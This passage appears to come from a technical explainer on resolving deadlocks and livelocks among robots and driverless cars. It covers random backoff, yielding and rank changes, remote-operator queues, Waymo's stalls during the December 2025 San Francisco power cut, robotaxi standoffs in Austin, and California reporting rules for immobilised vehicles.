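| Loop in the wait-for graph | Current reports from every agent | Livelock, starvation and unreported waits | Loops built from outdated reports |
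| Limit on standing still | A clock | Livelock | Long but ordinary waits |
| Progress check | A measure of distance to the goal | Agents that creep forward very slowly | Detours and ordinary queues |

A designer can use the progress check to raise the alarm and the graph to find the cause. If an agent is making no progress and the graph has no loop, the likely causes are livelock, starvation or an unreported wait. The remedy has to fit the cause. Mars Pathfinder's monitor, for example, correctly detected a missed deadline, but its resets did not fix the fault that caused it.

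### Random delay

Suppose two robots reach an empty crossing together, both start, and their monitors stop them both. If both wait the same fixed time before trying again, they will meet again. Instead, each can choose one of four time slots at random, and the robot with the earlier slot goes first.

There are 16 equally likely pairs of choices, and in four of them the robots choose the same slot. They therefore clash 25 per cent of the time. The chance that they clash three rounds running is

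$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%.$$

On average, they need 1.33 rounds. If they double the number of slots after each clash, from four to eight to 16, the chance of three clashes in a row falls to 1 in 512, but the later waits are longer.

Larger groups clash more often. With three robots and four slots, one robot has the earliest chosen slot to itself 66 per cent of the time. With ten robots, this falls to 19 per cent. A crowded crossing therefore needs more slots from the start.

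Each slot has to be long enough for one robot to start moving and the others to notice. The random choices must also be independent. Identical robots that start their random-number generators from the same value will choose the same slot every time, so each should include its identity number in the starting value.

Random delay needs no messages or ranking, which makes it attractive for agents from different companies. But an agent can gain an advantage by never waiting. When both robots pick their slots at random, each goes first in 37.5 per cent of rounds. If one always takes the earliest slot, it goes first in 75 per cent of rounds. If both do, they clash in every round.

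The method also can't help when each agent already holds what the other needs, as with Red and Blue in the two aisles.

### Backing up

In that case, one agent has to give up some of its space. Suppose cars A and B meet on a street with room for only one car between the parked ones. A can reach a gap by reversing 12 metres, and B would have to reverse 40. At one metre per second, A can clear the way in 12 seconds. B has to stay where it is until A is in the gap, because A may not have room to turn in if B follows too closely.

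Only one car should reverse, because if both back away and then both return, the deadlock becomes a livelock. If there are three cars behind A, the rearmost has to move first and the gap has to hold all four vehicles, so it may be quicker for B to reverse the 40 metres.

If the agent that can back up most easily is the one chosen to yield, an agent that is always near a gap can be kept from ever making progress. Credits like those for detours can spread the yielding more evenly among agents.

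Software agents can back out of a standoff by undoing their work, as in CoAgent, provided that the software delays any irreversible action until the risk of deadlock has passed.

### A temporary change of rank

A ranking can itself keep agents stuck, which is why Tao and colleagues' planner can suspend it near a dead end.

When two robots have no central planner, the one that gives up its precedence should commit to staying still or backing away before it tells the other. The other robot moves only after it receives that message. If the message gets lost, both wait and the standoff continues, but they don't both claim precedence.

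The temporary change in ranking should end with an event, such as the reversing robot reaching the gap, because a fixed time limit can bring the standoff back. If the robot needs 12 seconds to reach the gap and the original ranking returns after 10, the robot stops short and drives forward again. A separate alarm can cover the case where it never gets there.

The temporary ranking should affect only who goes first. Each robot's collision monitor must still be able to stop it.

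### Human operators as a shared resource

A person can resolve situations that the designer did not foresee, such as a robot mistaking a box for another robot. However, a limited number of people are available, and they need to know what the monitors are already doing. At Überlingen, an air traffic controller contradicted a monitor without knowing it.

Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request from a driverless car, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If requests rise from 20 to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach a person. Even if requests then fall back to 20 a minute, the backlog takes another ten minutes to clear. Cars that stop while they wait may also block others, which then send requests of their own.

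### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped before an intersection with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve round them.

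The videos do not show why the cars stopped. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in confirmation requests created a "backlog", and the slower replies added to the congestion.

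Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A car that asks for confirmation waits until someone responds. The afternoon went as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and for several hours the cars have no notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
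| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies take longer |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up parking and recalling the cars |

By Waymo's account, the requests formed a queue, and the cars shared a limited number of people who could answer them. The cars' backup action was to stop and wait, which kept them from entering a junction wrongly but took up road space that other traffic needed.

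Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the Commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. At most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car, including cars already parked out of the way. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand.

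The total doesn't measure how much the queue contributed. Waymo notes that the total may include stops for congested merges, other drivers' erratic behaviour and stationary vehicles ahead. It also says that, without expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it received. The detector therefore has the same weakness as any time limit. The Commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave only the 120-second threshold.

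A car waiting for a person who will eventually answer is in a queue, not a deadlock, but some of the cars may also have been deadlocked. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He speculates that the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse. Waymo's account fits a shortage of people or poor handling of the queue. A complete loss of communications is unlikely to be the main cause, because the company describes slow replies and nearly all the cars drove on, but it could explain individual stops.

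Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. One decision about a district can then replace hundreds about single junctions. This is probably more effective than hiring more people, because it is hard to staff for a shortage that lasts an hour on one day a year.

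Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the Commission's rulemaking needed to address. Smith wants developers and officials to plan more broadly for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. Smith has the stronger case on this point because the new measures are specific to traffic lights, and an earthquake or a flood could still produce a queue of other kinds of requests.

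### Which request to answer first

Smith suggests that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Suppose cars A, B and C are stopped in a line at a dark traffic light, with A in front, and all three have asked for help. If people answer C and then B, neither can move until someone answers A, and by then the earlier answers may be out of date. The wait-for graph gives the right order, because A is the only car that isn't waiting for another.

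The queue can also cause priority inversion. An ambulance stuck behind C has to wait for A, while A waits for staff who are answering less urgent requests elsewhere. One remedy, adapted from priority inheritance in computing, is to give A's request the priority of the most urgent vehicle that A is holding up. The proven limits on waiting time for computing jobs do not apply here, because nobody can guarantee how long a person takes to answer. Requests that hold up no urgent vehicle also need ageing, which raises their priority as they wait, or they could wait indefinitely.

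### Standoffs that bystanders and passengers recorded

In October 2026, a video showed robotaxis from three companies in a standoff on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) called it the first three-way case on film. The fullest description is in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Parked cars lined both sides of the street. A Waymo had met a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab was also stuck.

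According to the person who filmed the standoff, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room, but this didn't end it. The article calls this a deadlock, but if the description is accurate, the Waymo and the Cybercab were in a livelock, which a timer that resets with every movement could have missed. The article attributes the standoff to the companies' separate software, which cannot negotiate who goes first. This is plausible, but neither account includes a statement from any of the companies. The Waymo could have been edging forward because its planner predicted that the others would yield, because it was making room, or because a remote worker had told it to.

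The second Austin case followed in early November. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) describes online posts by Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab. One photo shows a Waymo stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, and another shows a second Waymo behind the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that the Waymo in front had turned right "directly into the wrong lane".

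The photos are consistent with a deadlock between the Cybercab and the Waymo in front, with the other Waymo blocking the Cybercab from reversing. They are equally consistent with a pause of a few seconds. Even if the cars were stuck, Waymo could have cleared the road without Tesla's cooperation by reversing its front car, if there was room behind it. A system that looked at each Waymo separately might not have detected that the two were trapping the Cybercab between them.

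Two cars from one company can also hold up a road by themselves. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a 91-second video from May 2026 by a woman stuck behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light. She said she waited through ten green lights before calling 911, and the headline puts the wait at 50 minutes. Ten cycles would take that long only if each lasted five minutes, so the count may cover only part of the wait. The Waymos may have been waiting for help, or one may have had a fault that trapped the other.

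None of these recordings shows which monitor held a car in place, or whether a monitor was involved at all. The companies' records could settle the main questions:

| Incident | Open question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | How much of the stopping time did cars spend in the queue for help? | Times of every request, reply and departure |
| Traffic light, May 2026 | Did both cars fail, or did one trap the other? | Each car's reason for stopping, and its contact with remote staff |
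| Austin, October 2026 | Why did neither the forward nor the backward movements clear the road? | Planned paths and monitor interventions for all three cars, on one clock |
| Austin, November 2026 | Did the cars get stuck, and could the front Waymo reverse? | Stopping times and rear sensor data |

No single company has all the records for the October case. Waymo has also asked the Commission to keep the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential, and it released the San Francisco total voluntarily.

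### What operators have to report in California

In April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules that include reports on stuck vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV had previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Those sources are a poor way to detect stuck vehicles. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority warned that reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night when few people were about.

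The rules define a "vehicle immobilization" as a case where a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must include how long the vehicle was stopped, how the company tried to move it, and whether it was on rail tracks, blocking an emergency vehicle or interfering with an emergency scene. The requirement applies to both testing and commercial service.

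An earlier version of the definition referred to "manual intervention". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department specified driving by a person because commenters had asked for clarity. Under the new wording, a car that waits 20 minutes for a remote worker's confirmation and then drives on by itself does not meet the definition. The Assembly's paper gives the San Francisco power cut as an example of immobilisation, but more than 96 per cent of Waymo's stoppage events that day ended with the car driving on by itself, so those stops would not count. A designer who wants to detect standoffs should use the Commission's broader measure, even though it includes false alarms. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's rules leave the Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged.

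Under the draft rules for driverless testing that the California DMV (2026) published in January, companies would report monthly, starting 120 days after the rules took effect. In one field, they would state whether several vehicles "of the same manufacturer" were immobilised within 50 metres of each other. A standoff between Waymo, Zoox and Tesla vehicles would therefore appear as up to three unconnected reports. The DMV could still match them, because each report would give the time and the coordinates, the latter to four decimal places of a degree, or about 11 metres of latitude.

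The listed fields do not include the cause of the stop. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and someone reading a report with only these fields could not tell such a prank from a deadlock or a queue for help. The DMV can ask a company for more information about an incident. It can also now restrict a fleet's size, area or hours, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

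These are California rules, so they would not have covered the two standoffs in Austin.

### Right of way between companies

The adopted California rules rank emergency officials above the companies' control of their cars. From July 2026, the California DMV requires companies running light driverless vehicles commercially to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. When an official orders vehicles out of an area, the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. Companies also need a backup communications network, which addresses one of Smith's concerns.

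These provisions can clear a standoff once an official has noticed it, but they do not determine which of two robotaxis should give way. Ordinary traffic law covers some cases. In California, for example, if two vehicles meet on a hill too narrow for them to pass, the one going downhill must give way and, if necessary, reverse, but this rule does not apply on a level street.

In Austin, the three companies' cars cannot communicate with each other, according to 凤凰网. A shared protocol could be fairly small. Each stationary car would send its identity number and the distance it would have to reverse to let the other pass, or a message that it could not reverse. The car with the shorter distance would back up, and the identity numbers would break a tie, as they do in TCAS II. In the November case, the Cybercab would have reported that it could not reverse, so the Waymo in front would have had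 to reverse if it had room.

Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the distance, so each car should check the other's claim with its own sensors where it can. If neither car can reverse, the cars behind them have to join the exchange. A car that receives no reply should treat the other as a human-driven vehicle and ask for help if the road is still blocked after a few random delays.
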